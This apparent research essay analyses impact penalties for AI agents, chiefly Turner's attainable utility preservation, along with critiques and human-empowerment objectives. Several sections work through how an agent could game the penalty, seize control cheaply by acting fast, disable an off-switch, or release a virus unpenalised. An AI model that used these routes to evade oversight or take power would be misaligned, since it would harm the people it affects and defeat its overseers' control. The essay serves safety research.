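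He also argued that equal changes in attainable utility can represent very different amounts of power. He thought an agent could go from 0.5 to 0.9 just by being more useful to its designers and taking some basic security precautions, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people, because each gain requires more resources than the last. These are intuitions for which he offered no derivation.

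The old normalizer ranks these two changes in the wrong order. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a scaled penalty of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 gives 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. Most of this drop comes from the numerator, which can shrink without limit. Turner blamed the denominator, which grows with the agent's power, but it can't exceed 1, so from 0.5 it can at most double.

The ceiling bound also applies to later designs such as Nayebi's extension of AUP. Nayebi weights the penalty more heavily than the task, but a larger weight can make up for a small penalty only if someone knows how small the penalty will be.

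### Rebuilding the penalty in four steps

Turner began with a single auxiliary goal as a stand-in for power. It gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step it is switched on. He assumed the agent could compute optimal plans instantly. Hoarding resources and taking over the world both make an agent better able to survive, so the goal seemed to work well. But a very capable agent might find unusual ways to get much better at its task without getting measurably better at surviving.

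**The primary goal becomes the only auxiliary goal.** Turner based this change on his catastrophic convergence conjecture, the idea that agents with flawed goals cause catastrophes because they seek power. An agent seeks power to achieve its own goal, so the penalty should apply when it becomes more able to achieve that goal. The ability being measured is now the agent's ability at the task itself, so the agent can't improve at the task without changing the measurement.

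*Towards a New Impact Measure* had already suggested both the survival goal and this one, which it summarized as "gain utility, while also not changing your ability to gain utility". In a later review of that post, Turner preferred the second goal, partly because it requires no information about human values.

Turner argues that limiting how much of its primary reward R the agent can attain also limits how much R_AUP, the reward after the penalty, it can attain. R_AUP is R minus a penalty, so the agent can never attain more R_AUP than R. He was responding to the objection that the agent maximizes R_AUP rather than R, so its ability to collect R_AUP might increase sharply while its ability to collect R stayed the same. He noted that attainable R_AUP could still rise until it equaled attainable R.

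**Ignore immediate reward.** Q*(s, a), where the star marks optimal play, includes the reward the agent receives for the action itself. If the penalty uses Q-values for the primary goal, it penalizes the agent for doing its job. Suppose making a paperclip earns 0.01 and changes nothing else. The whole 0.01 would count as increased ability, although the agent can do no more than before. Turner therefore compared only what the agent could attain afterwards:

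Gain(s, a) = E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)].

Here s′ is the state after action *a*, s″ is the state after inaction, V* is the attainable utility from a state, and E is the average over chance outcomes. The agent can now collect any amount of immediate reward, as long as its future prospects don't improve. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for an agent to maximize its immediate reward.

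**Divide by the cost of doing nothing.** The new normalizer is

V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅),

the difference between what the agent could attain by acting optimally from the start and what it could attain if it first did nothing for one step. As an agent gets close to the ceiling, this difference shrinks along with the gains it scales. If it is zero, doing nothing is already optimal and the agent does nothing.

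**Count only increases.** The agent has no reason to reduce its own prospects at its primary goal, and a cautious plan will often reduce them slightly, for instance by using up a one-off opportunity. Turner didn't want to discourage such plans, so he stopped penalizing losses, which also means that destruction adds nothing unless it improves the agent's prospects. The complete formula is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · max(Gain(s, a), 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅)).

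The table applies both normalizers to three invented agents, with all values rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Best attainable, V*(s) | Attainable after inaction, Q*(s, ∅) | Gain from the action | Gain ÷ Q*(s, ∅) | Gain ÷ (V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 0.99990 | 0.99989 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.5 |

With λ = 0.67, the second agent's penalty for the action is 0.0003 under the old normalizer and 0.335 under the new one. The new penalty is the same for all three agents because each gains half as much from the action as it would lose by waiting a step.

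The ratio also has an upper limit of 1/γ when an action earns at least as much immediate reward as inaction, because V*(s) is at least Q*(s, a). For a patient agent, this limit is barely above 1. The ratio reaches it when the action is the best one available and neither the action nor inaction earns any immediate reward. An agent that prepares for its task as efficiently as possible therefore incurs a penalty of about λ at every step, however close it is to the ceiling.

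Turner thought the design would take fairly little computation, since the agent only has to predict attainable utility for its main goal. But like the impact unit, the new normalizer needs accurate estimates. If the second agent's two values could each be off by 0.0005, the estimate of the 0.001 denominator could be anywhere from 0 to 0.002. The third agent would need estimates 100 times more accurate.

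### A check in one gridworld

Turner tried the new formula in Correction, the level where the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. The earlier model-free AUP agent disables the switch whenever λ is 1 or less. The only substantial penalty it receives is for ending the run. With the new formula, the agent disables the switch only when λ is 0.125 or less. At λ = 0.67, the value used in the 2019 experiments, it should therefore accept shutdown.

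Reaching the goal also no longer adds to the penalty, because ending the run lowers the agent's prospects. Turner reported that the penalty instead comes from following the optimal route to the goal. If each step of that route adds about λ to the penalty, a threshold of 0.125 corresponds to eight steps, since 8 × 0.125 = 1.

By the same arithmetic, the penalty for disabling the switch is no larger than the penalty for an ordinary step. Even at the last moment before shutdown, when disabling it raises the agent's prospects from zero, the normalizer is just as large, because the agent would lose everything by waiting. If the level had no off-switch and a harmless goal were eight penalized steps away, the agent would also refuse to go there when λ was above 0.125. Moving at half the pace wouldn't help, since it would halve the penalty per step but double the number of steps. The check therefore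 shows that the agent accepts correction over a wider range of λ, but part of the reason may be that it avoids long tasks in general.

A commenter raised a similar worry about performance. Suppose a machine that does not discount future reward can earn 0.1 per step by stamping metal discs, or can spend five steps assembling a device and earn 1 on the sixth. Over six steps, stamping earns 0.6 and assembly earns 1. Stamping carries no penalty because the machine's prospects stay the same, but each of the five preparatory steps incurs a penalty of about λ, even though assembling the device gives the machine no power over anyone. The machine therefore assembles the device only if 1 − 5λ is more than 0.6, which requires λ below 0.08. Turner was sympathetic to the commenter's objection and thought there might be a better way to express "do the thing without gaining power to do it".

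He left open whether the formula would lead agents in richer environments to choose the mild plans designers want, and suggested experiments to test this. The gridworld could not settle the question because its agent has few plans to choose from.

### A very good option makes other gains cheap

Another commenter objected that the new normalizer depends on the best available action, so if that action is extremely good, moderately good actions receive only a small penalty even when they increase the agent's power.

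The second agent in the table had a gain of 0.0005, which gave a ratio of 0.5. Suppose an opportunity arises that will vanish if the agent waits, so that it can attain 0.990 by acting at once but only 0.890 after a step of inaction. The normalizer rises from 0.001 to 0.1, so a different action with a gain of 0.01 has a ratio of only 0.1. The agent gains 20 times as much as before and incurs a fifth of the penalty.

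The commenter expected an agent to exploit this by concentrating its opportunities into particular moments. For example, it might give up the ability to colonize distant galaxies in exchange for total control of the Milky Way.

Turner replied that what matters is whether catastrophic plans get a much larger penalty than reasonable ones, as his theorem about lowering λ requires, and he thought they would. Designers can limit rewards to between 0 and 1, and he expected reasonable plans to earn at least about 20% of the maximum. For instance, an agent might think that if it does what people want, there is a 40% chance they will let it have 95% of the maximum reward, which gives an expected reward of 38% of the maximum. He later added that he didn't know what would happen if reasonable plans earned very little, as they might if a catastrophe were coming anyway.

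Limiting rewards doesn't remove the problem, since every value in the example already lies between 0 and 1. The cap on the ratio also makes the theorem's condition harder to meet. In Turner's example, catastrophes had to have ten times the impact of reasonable plans. If no single step can count for much more than 1, a ten-step catastrophe totals about 10, so reasonable plans would have to stay below 1. A harmless task with two fully penalized preparatory steps would exceed that.

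The commenter also thought the design relied too much on intuition, because many other penalty functions would have met the stated aims equally well. Turner argued that every change except the denominator followed directly from the idea of penalizing an agent for becoming more able to achieve its goal. He chose the denominator by considering which rescaling would make sense in many situations. He said the formula might work for an artificial general intelligence, but that nobody should use it for one yet.

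### Power the agent always had

Rohin Shah raised a more fundamental objection. In the theory behind Turner's proposal, an event has impact on an agent when it changes what the agent expects to be able to attain. But an optimal agent in a predictable world already knows what it will do and what will result, so its expectations never change. Turner agreed and extended the point to worlds with chance, where the agent may have good or bad luck but its expected attainable utility does not change on average. In a sense, the agent always had the power it appears to gain, and observers only realise this later.

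Stuart Armstrong made a similar point when another reader suggested that AUP only has to stop agents from gaining power they don't yet have. He answered that an AI starts out with enormous potential power, which is all the power it could accumulate with its best strategy, and that the penalty is supposed to stop it from turning this into actual power. But attainable utility assumes the best strategy from the start, so it already includes most of the potential power and changes little when the agent gains that power.

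A hypothetical example shows how much of this problem the new normalizer solves. Suppose an agent can either do routine work that earns 0.5 per step and changes nothing, or spend 100 steps seizing control and then earn 1 per step. With γ = 0.9999, its rescaled attainable utility is already 0.990 before it acts, because the takeover is its best plan, and succeeding raises that value only to 1.

With the old normalizer, each step of the takeover has a ratio of about 0.0001, so all 100 steps add up to 0.01. With the new one, each ratio is about 1 and the total is 100. Routine work carries no penalty in either case, since it leaves the agent's best plan as good as it was. The new normalizer therefore penalizes the right plan, but it still needs a large λ, because the penalty ends once the takeover succeeds while the extra reward continues. Over the long run the takeover earns about 4,900 more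 than routine work, so λ has to exceed about 49 with the new normalizer and about 490,000 with the old one.

The new penalty measures how long the takeover takes, not how much power the agent ends up with, so a faster agent receives a smaller total penalty.

| Steps needed to seize control | Total penalty before multiplying by λ | λ needed to deter the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 100 | about 49 |
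| 10 | about 10 | about 500 |
| 1 | about 1 | about 5,000 |

All three agents are nearly saturated, and the new normalizer keeps the penalty per step at about λ for each. But a λ that deters the slowest agent is much too small for the other two, so designers would again have to retune it as agents became more capable.

The formula registers a gain only because it compares acting with a step of inaction, even though an optimal agent would not choose to wait. Shah described such workarounds as measuring power relative to "dumber" beliefs than the agent really has, and thought they waste the AI's understanding of the world. The alternative was a stand-in for power, such as survival, which an agent could exploit. He said that if he wanted a neat definition, he might look at worlds with several agents, where expectations do change because no agent can model everything perfectly.

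He also doubted that "optimize for X without becoming more able to optimize for X" means anything. Optimizing over time largely means getting into a better position to achieve X later. An agent that may not do that can only pursue immediate reward, which he thought would make it useless.

Turner answered with the example of a factory owner who tells a manager to make many paperclips this month but threatens to fire the manager for upgrading machines or increasing capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also distinguished making ten paperclips a day from making ten a day while secretly controlling a worldwide conglomerate that could make millions. The manager has become far more powerful in the second case, although the output is the same.

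Shah replied that the instruction makes sense only because it names particular forbidden acts. He asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, buy another factory, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel supplier that reduced the defect rate. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions. He still thought there was a real concept to find, but he had no definition of it. Under the 2020 formula, all of Shah's examples, including repairs, would count as gains if they let the manager make more paperclips later.

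Critics also found ways for an agent to game the 2020 measure, and Turner thought it somewhat more likely than not that no clean fix exists. But he pointed out that people had often declared AUP unworkable because of problems that turned out to be fixable. Armstrong replied that people had just as often declared that an impact measure would work before he found a way to break it.

### Measuring the distance from the maximum

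Turner's remark about 0.9 and 0.99 suggests another approach, given here only as an illustration. Instead of measuring how much attainable utility changes, the penalty could measure the factor by which the shortfall from the maximum changes. With u again standing for rescaled attainable utility, the shortfall is 1 − u. The penalty for one auxiliary goal would be

|log₁₀((1 − u(∅)) / (1 − u(a)))|,

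which is 1 for every tenfold change in the shortfall, up or down. The table uses Turner's figures and the earlier example of an agent with many possible outcomes and randomly drawn goals.

| Change | Change ÷ attainable utility under inaction | Shortfall penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 1 |
| 10 outcomes to 5 | 0.083 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 outcomes to 500,000 | 0.000001 | 0.30 |
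| 1,000,000 outcomes to 1,000 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 outcomes to a trillion | 0.000001 | 6 |

The move from 0.9 to 0.99 now gets a larger penalty than the move from 0.5 to 0.9, as Turner thought it should. Destroying half of the outcomes gets roughly the same penalty whether the agent starts with ten or a million.

A single λ can therefore work for agents of different capability. In the earlier example, a careful plan earns 0.9 and uses up 1% of the agent's outcomes, while a destructive plan earns 1 and uses up half. The agent prefers the careful plan to both destruction and inaction when λ is between about 0.34 and 206, and this range is almost the same for a thousand outcomes as for a million. Dividing by a reference action kept the range this stable only when that action always used up the same share of the agent's outcomes.

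If the agent can fully achieve a goal, its shortfall is zero, and this measure counts even a brief delay as an infinite change. Designers could add a small constant to every shortfall, but changes much smaller than that constant would again add almost nothing to the penalty. Like the impact unit, the measure would also magnify small errors in the agent's estimates.

Krakovna's concern about irrelevant details would also return in a new form. With random goals over complete states of the world, breaking a vase for good halves the number of states the agent can reach, so the penalty is 0.30 however many arrangements of air molecules remain. Permanently losing control of any other two-way detail, such as which of two positions a speck of dust occupies, also halves that number, so it would count as much as breaking the vase. With λ = 1, losing control of four such specks would outweigh a task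 reward of 1, so the agent might never act.

The shortfall measure barely changes when the agent is far below the maximum. Suppose the agent could turn one ten-thousandth of the galaxy's matter into paperclips, the goal used earlier. If it destroys half of its factories, its shortfall rises from 0.9999 to 0.99995, and the penalty is about 0.00002, compared with 0.5 under the old normalizer. To choose between the two measures, designers would therefore have to know how close to the maximum an agent could get on each goal, which would change as the agent improved.

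## An escaped laboratory virus that costs the agent nothing

An impact penalty can also be zero for an agent that is far below the ceiling. Krakovna gave an example in 2020, while arguing with Turner about his rescaled penalty, which counts only increases in an agent's ability to do its own task. An AI in a synthetic biology laboratory earns reward by designing new viruses. It accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic that kills most or all life on the planet. If the pandemic doesn't help the AI earn more reward, the penalty for it is zero, whereas reading biology textbooks would be penalized because it would make the AI better at designing viruses.

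In an invented example, the AI can earn a reward of 0.5 per step, or spend one step reading a textbook and earn 0.6 per step from then on. With γ = 0.996, its rescaled attainable utility is 0.5976 before reading and 0.6 afterwards, a gain of 0.0024. Waiting a step would reduce it by almost the same amount, so the ratio of the two changes is about 1 and the penalty is about λ.

Later the AI vents an incubator without filtering the air, and the virus gets out. If the laboratory runs by itself, the AI can still earn 0.6 per step, so its gain is zero. If the deaths cripple the laboratory and the AI can earn only 0.1 per step, its gain is −0.5, which the formula replaces with zero. In the second case the AI already has a reason to keep the virus in, because it would lose most of its future reward. Turner stopped counting losses because an agent needs no penalty to make it protect its own future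 reward. But an AI that doesn't need the people who die has no such reason to contain the virus, and the formula doesn't penalize it for the release.

A different normalizer would not help, because zero divided by anything is still zero. The deaths might produce a gain by removing people who could switch the AI off, unless the loss of useful staff cancelled it. But the ratio in the 2020 formula can barely exceed 1 for a patient agent, so killing everyone who might interfere would add about as much to the penalty as reading one textbook.

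### The same escape with random auxiliary goals

Krakovna preferred random auxiliary goals partly because designers can use them to penalize losses. The 2019 design does this, and it registers the pandemic if the agent depends on people for staff, power and supplies.

Suppose each step lasts an hour and γ is 0.9999. If the agent can keep working normally for *d* hours after the people die and then shuts down permanently, it loses a fraction γ^d of its attainable utility on every goal. If it instead needs *d* hours to replace the people and can do nothing else during that time, it loses a fraction 1 − γ^d, as with the broken machine.

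| What happens to the agent after the people die | Loss in attainable utility | Cost to the agent with λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| It runs for 30 days, then shuts down for good | 93% | 0.62 |
| It runs for a year, then shuts down for good | 42% | 0.28 |
| It runs for ten years, then shuts down for good | 0.016% | 0.0001 |
| It spends 30 days replacing staff and suppliers | 7% | 0.05 |
| It spends one day replacing them | 0.24% | 0.0016 |
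| It already has its own robots, power and supplies | 0 | 0 |

The penalty protects people only while the agent needs them, and only if losing them would affect it soon enough. An agent with ten years of fuel and spare parts still depends on people, but at this γ it gives almost no weight to what happens after ten years. A higher γ makes the penalty larger here, although it made the penalty smaller for damage the agent could repair. With γ = 0.99999, the loss in the ten-year case rises from 0.016% to 42%.

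The agent in the last row does not have to be saturated. A mediocre program in a fully automated building might attain only 0.3 on each goal before the pandemic and still attain 0.3 afterward. Saturation makes the problem more general, because an agent that can get close to the maximum after any loss can do so even after losing everyone who used to help it.

The remedy depends on why the penalty is small. If the formula ignores losses, designers can change it to count them. If the agent is nearly saturated and loses very little, a smaller normalizer can magnify the loss. For the agent that needs a day to replace everyone, a reference action that sets it back by one second would make the pandemic count as about 86,000 impact units. If the agent loses nothing, neither change raises the penalty.

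Krakovna's virus escapes by accident, which weakens even the protection in the top row. Attainable utility is an average over possible outcomes, so a small risk of a pandemic adds only a small penalty. Suppose a pandemic would kill everyone, and the power would fail within a month of their deaths, shutting the agent down. The agent has a short task worth 1, which it will finish before then. At γ = 0.9999, skipping the air filter to finish an hour sooner is worth 0.0001. With λ = 0.67, the agent will skip the filter unless doing so adds more than about a 1 in 6,200 chance of a pandemic.

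These figures also assume that the agent's own action releases the virus. If a seal is about to fail and only the agent can mend it in time, inaction is a harmful baseline, as it was for the car on the winding road. The agent would incur no penalty for letting the seal fail, but it would incur one for mending the seal if it depends on people.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's case for penalizing only gains rests on a claim about why AI would cause catastrophes, which he set out in 2020 in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*. According to the conjecture, the best policies (rules for choosing actions) for an unaligned goal tend to cause catastrophes, because seeking power helps to achieve such a goal. A goal is aligned if the best policies for it, for a sufficiently patient agent, do what people want. A catastrophe is an event that destroys people's ability to get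 what they want.

The conjecture follows from two claims. The first is that as long as people still control the future, they can expect to do reasonably well in the long run, so no catastrophe has happened. The second is that, realistically, an agent has an incentive to take control away from people only if doing so makes it better able to achieve its own goal. If both are true, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe, and designers can penalize gains in power without knowing what people value.

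The word "tend" allows for exceptions, and Turner named several. Some badly specified goals are best served by doing nothing. An "evil" goal could reward harm directly, and an AI that mismanaged a power grid could set off a nuclear war. At the end of the series of posts that includes the conjecture, he gave it a 70% chance of being true and noted that Krakovna had contrary intuitions.

She replied that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change do not require anyone to take over the world. She thought the world was fragile enough that a superintelligent AI could fairly easily trigger one of these without seeking power. Turner's claim about control is the weaker of the two, because people can lose control of the future without anyone else gaining it. An asteroid strike, one of Turner's own examples of a catastrophe, would have this effect.

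The virus does not strictly refute the conjecture, which concerns what makes a catastrophic policy optimal, because nothing rewards the AI for causing a pandemic. But if filtering the air takes time and the AI's reward doesn't depend on people, its best policy is to skip the filter. The AI then causes a catastrophe by saving a little time, without seeking power. Whether such shortcuts are a likelier route to catastrophe than power grabs is an empirical question, and both sides relied mainly on intuition. Even a fairly rare exception matters for a penalty that counts only gains, because nothing in the penalty deters it.

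Another reader had raised a similar case on a smaller scale. An AI assistant is supposed to keep someone healthy, but its designers specified the goal so badly that it scores highest when the person is dead and can no longer fall ill. Killing the person doesn't make the assistant more powerful. Turner agreed that an agent might do bad things of this kind but said they were not catastrophes in his sense, since they did not threaten humanity's existence. He couldn't say the same of Krakovna's virus, which does threaten it.

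People's goals differ from the agent's, so limiting the agent's ability to pursue its own goal helps people only under two conditions. The limit must also keep the agent's power low, and low power must leave everyone else about as able to pursue their goals as they would be without the agent. Shah doubted that the penalty would meet the first condition unless it was strong enough to make the agent do nothing. The virus violates the second, since the agent can remain as weak as before while everyone else loses almost everything.

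The mathematics behind the conjecture is also disputed. Turner and others proved theorems about when optimal policies tend to seek power, but those theorems assume that the agent can observe the full state of the world. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems of this kind, including the 2021 results by Turner and colleagues. If power-seeking is less widespread than the theorems suggest, there is less reason to penalize only power-seeking.

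Krakovna wanted a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do it while taking over the world, or do nothing. The designers would have to show that the agent chose the harmless plan, rather than switching from takeover to inaction as they raised λ. She expected the 2020 penalty to produce only takeover or inaction, because it sets the task reward directly against the penalty. To cover her virus example, the test would also need a plan that puts the strawberry on the plate and destroys something the agent has no use for.

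### When an agent's abilities stand in for people's

Krakovna also expected the 2020 penalty to do badly in SafeLife, where an agent with a random auxiliary goal had caused fewer side effects. Turner agreed, but said that the conjecture was not relevant there. The conjecture is about the real world, or other complex worlds with several agents, and no one in SafeLife can lose power to the agent. He argued that people can act on a SafeLife level only through the agent, so it preserves their abilities if it preserves its own.

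Krakovna objected that if she cared only about the green patterns and the agent destroyed them all, it would be "cold comfort" that the agent had not sought power. She would call their loss a catastrophe if nobody could make new ones. Turner's argument explains why random goals can help in this case. If people can act only through the agent, a pattern that the agent can't restore is lost to them too. But the argument doesn't justify the 2020 penalty, which would not count that loss, and Turner called penalties based on the agent's own reward "wildly inappropriate" for problems like SafeLife.

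Turner and colleagues did not model any other agent in their SafeLife experiments. As in the gridworlds, they relied on designers being able to correct the agent's goal. Turner later formalized this reasoning in his thesis with a "delayed specification assistance game", in which the agent starts work before a person reveals the true goal. Turner and colleagues also used this game to test whether penalizing side effects solves a well-defined problem.

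In one version, the person has a fixed probability *p* of revealing the goal at each step. The agent then acts as if it collected, in each state *s*,

(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E_R[V_R(s)],

with future steps discounted by (1 − p)γ. R̄(s) is the average reward of that state over all the goals the agent considers possible, and the last term is its average attainable utility over those goals. The agent should do something that is probably useful while staying able to do whatever the person eventually asks. Preserving its abilities is the right solution here, because the agent will carry out the true goal itself once it learns what that is.

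But *p* is fixed, so the agent cannot stop the person from revealing the goal, whereas in Krakovna's example it kills the person. The agent with a million possible outcomes and randomly scored goals can attain 0.999999 on average if someone tells it the goal, but only 1/2 if nobody is left to tell it, whichever outcome it picks. The pandemic therefore halves the agent's expected score on the true goal, while its attainable utility for each goal stays the same. AUP does not register this loss, because it calculates each attainable utility as if the agent already knew which goal to pursue.

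The agent must also be willing to accept the new goal. On AXRP in 2021, Filan suggested that an agent's abilities come close to people's when people control the agent and mainly act through it. Turner agreed that AUP's usefulness depends on people being able to correct the agent. Otherwise, the agent would keep pursuing an imperfect goal, perhaps in a milder form. He thought AUP could help people switch an agent off in some settings, but he would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent correctable on that basis.

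Outside SafeLife, people farm, run hospitals and look after each other without relying on an AI. An agent can destroy their ability to do these things without losing any of its own abilities. In an example from Turner's 2020 series, one person seizes another's settlement, fortifies it and hires guards. Only the new owner can now achieve the first owner's goal, by leaving and letting the first owner have the land back, but the new owner has no reason to do so. If AUP measured the new owner's abilities, it could still count the first owner's goal as perfectly achievable.

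### Whether fear of being switched off would keep the agent careful

Turner had another reason to worry more about power than about broken objects. He suggested that a smart enough system might realise that breaking vases would get it into trouble, and so avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it.

The risk of being switched off can deter visible damage. An agent that earns reward steadily at γ = 0.9999 gains 0.01% of its attainable reward by saving an hour. If breaking a vase to save that hour raises the agent's chance of being switched off for good by more than 1 in 10,000, it loses more than it gains. This deterrent comes from the agent's own reward, so it works even when the impact penalty is zero. But it depends on people noticing the damage and tracing it to the agent in time to respond. An intelligent agent could learn which vases nobody will miss, and the deterrent gives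 it no reason to avoid damage that appears only after it has finished its task.

The same reasoning might keep the AI careful with a virus that spreads slowly, since someone could trace the outbreak to the laboratory and switch the AI off. That threat no longer deters the AI if it expects people to die before they find the source. Breaking a vase doesn't harm the people who would object, but a pandemic can kill them. The 2020 penalty does nothing to prevent this if their deaths leave the AI no better at designing viruses.

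### Later views

Neither Krakovna nor Turner seems to have returned to the virus example, but both moved away from impact measures. On AXRP, Turner said he was leaning towards thinking that there was no clean way to stop an agent from seeking power by changing what it maximizes. Even if someone found a penalty that worked, he expected companies to compete by allowing their agents more and more impact. In 2022 he called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence. Krakovna agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion, and said she had also moved on. She still thought it useful to study why agents seek power.

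Turner has since added a note to the conjecture post warning that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as an AI's goal. In 2024 he wrote that he sometimes imagined retracting his main paper on power-seeking, because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies are a practical guide to what training produces. He also found the old worry about vases quaint. A robot built on a language model would probably understand that its owner doesn't want things broken, though it might still break a vase because it failed to predict the effects of its actions.

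That kind of mistake is more like Krakovna's accident than a bid for power. Counting losses as well as gains would not prevent it, because an agent that doesn't foresee the escape will not include its effects when calculating attainable utilities, even if the agent depends heavily on the people who would die.

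## Agents that are scored on what other people can still achieve

AUP does not penalize the agent for the escaped virus if the agent can achieve just as much without the people who die. A measure of what those people could have achieved would register their deaths, and it need not weaken as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose a person can bring about ten outcomes and an agent makes five of them impossible. On randomly scored goals, the person's attainable utility falls by 0.076, whether the agent has ten possible outcomes or a million.

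### A reward that includes other people's futures

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, built such a measure into an agent's reward. In their basic version, the agent does its task alone, and other people then act in the world it leaves behind. The agent doesn't need to know who they are. It has a list of possible value functions V, each of which gives the total reward that someone could expect from a given state, and a probability P(V) for each one. During the task it receives its ordinary reward times a weight α₁. When it finishes in state s′, it also receives

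γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′),

the average future reward of the others, times a second weight α₂. With α₂ = 0, the agent ignores everyone else. The values assume that other people follow habits they already have, so the agent counts what they would actually get and not what a perfect planner could get in their place.

Several variants change how the agent combines these futures. It can consider only the worst case, give each person a separate weight, or count losses relative to the starting state and ignore gains. In one example, agents take turns playing with a doll and leave it somewhere for the next one. An agent that uses the average moves the doll closer to most of the others, and one that considers only the worst case moves it to shorten the longest walk. An agent that counts only losses leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make someone's walk longer.

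The main experiments use a gridworld in which two agents must each build a box and need the same key to enter the factory. In one version they work at the same time, and the second agent follows a fixed routine while the first learns what to do with α₁ = 1 and different values of α₂.

| Weight on the other agent, α₂ | What the first agent does | Its own reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
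| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the other a loss of 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. Higher weights can produce less welcome behaviour. In another example, an agent that puts a high weight on one person's garden spends 50 on a fence that forces a third person to take a longer route.

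Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that an agent might also avoid finishing, since it receives the others' future rewards only at the end and these may be negative. They prove that this cannot happen if rewards are not discounted, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and the agent has some way to finish. Their experiments did not vary how capable the agent was.

### Power as an objective

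Later work often drops the separate task and makes people's power the agent's whole objective. Empowerment, a measure of this power that dates from 2005, is how much someone's actions can influence what happens next. A person who can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable futures has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants. When a programmer's next lines are easy to predict, writing them gives the programmer little influence over the result. The researchers therefore trained an assistant on existing programs to complete the longest stretch that was sufficiently predictable to another language model, then stop and leave the next decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. The assistant also raised a simulated programmer's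 success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant with ordinary supervised training. The method uses predictability as a stand-in for empowerment and has no term for damage, so these results are evidence about helpfulness only.

Empowerment also counts influence over things that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot can let a person either reach any of four goals or flip seven useless switches. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment and the goals give about 3.7. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore offers the switches, and the person reaches none of the goals. Krakovna's worry about air molecules is similar, but it concerns the agent's influence rather than the person's.

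Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person could attain. A goal *g* is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in. The person's capability for that goal, C_g(s), is 1 if the world is already in such a state and 0 if the run ends without reaching one. Otherwise,

C_g(s) = γₕ · E[C_g(s′)],

where γₕ is the discount factor for people's goals. This is the discounted probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, given how the AI and everyone else will behave. A goal that is certain to be reached in N steps has a capability of γₕ^N, as in relative reachability.

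The rest of the formula adds up these capabilities over goals, people and time:

- Power of one person: I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ, summed over all goals.
- Power of everyone at present: P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I(s)), summed over all people.
- Long-term power: L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^k · 2^(−η·P(s_k)))^ρ], summed over future steps *k*.
- The AI then chooses each action with a probability proportional to (E[2^(−L(s′))])^(−β).

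A person who can attain any of *k* goals immediately and with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in total is worth 0 bits. Higher values of ξ, η and ρ make the AI more averse to inequality between people, uneven power over time, and uncertainty. The discount factor γᵣ sets how much the AI cares about later power, and β sets how strongly it prefers actions that give people more power. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because their measure will probably miss some important aspect of power, and an AI that fully maximized the measure might ruin that aspect.

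Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version that adds up power in the same way. In a small gridworld, a locked door blocks a person's way to a square they want to reach. The robot doesn't know which square the person wants, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. With ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β = 5, it learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The level had only one person and no task that conflicted with that person's power, so it tested whether the objective leads the robot to help but not whether it prevents damage.

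### Differences near the top of the scale

The logarithm in I(s) keeps losses noticeable even when a person has a great many options. The table compares I(s) with average attainable utility on randomly scored goals. For the power figures, each outcome is its own goal, which the person can attain immediately and with certainty.

| A person's possible outcomes | Loss in average attainable utility | Loss in power |
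|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 0.076 | 1 bit |
| 1,000,000 to 500,000 | 0.000001 | 1 bit |
| 1,000,000 to 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 bits |

The formula also gives more weight to an increase in the chance of achieving a goal when that chance is already high. With ζ = 2, going from 90% to 100% adds 0.19 to the sum, while going from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01. But the formula doesn't magnify tiny shortfalls. If the chance of success on every goal fell from 0.999999 to 0.999998, the person would lose only about three millionths of a bit.

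The AI's choices preserve these differences. With the gridworld test's parameters and ρ = 1, it would choose an action that permanently lowered everyone's power by one bit about 1/45 as often as one that changed nothing. That ratio is the same whether people started with ten options or a million.

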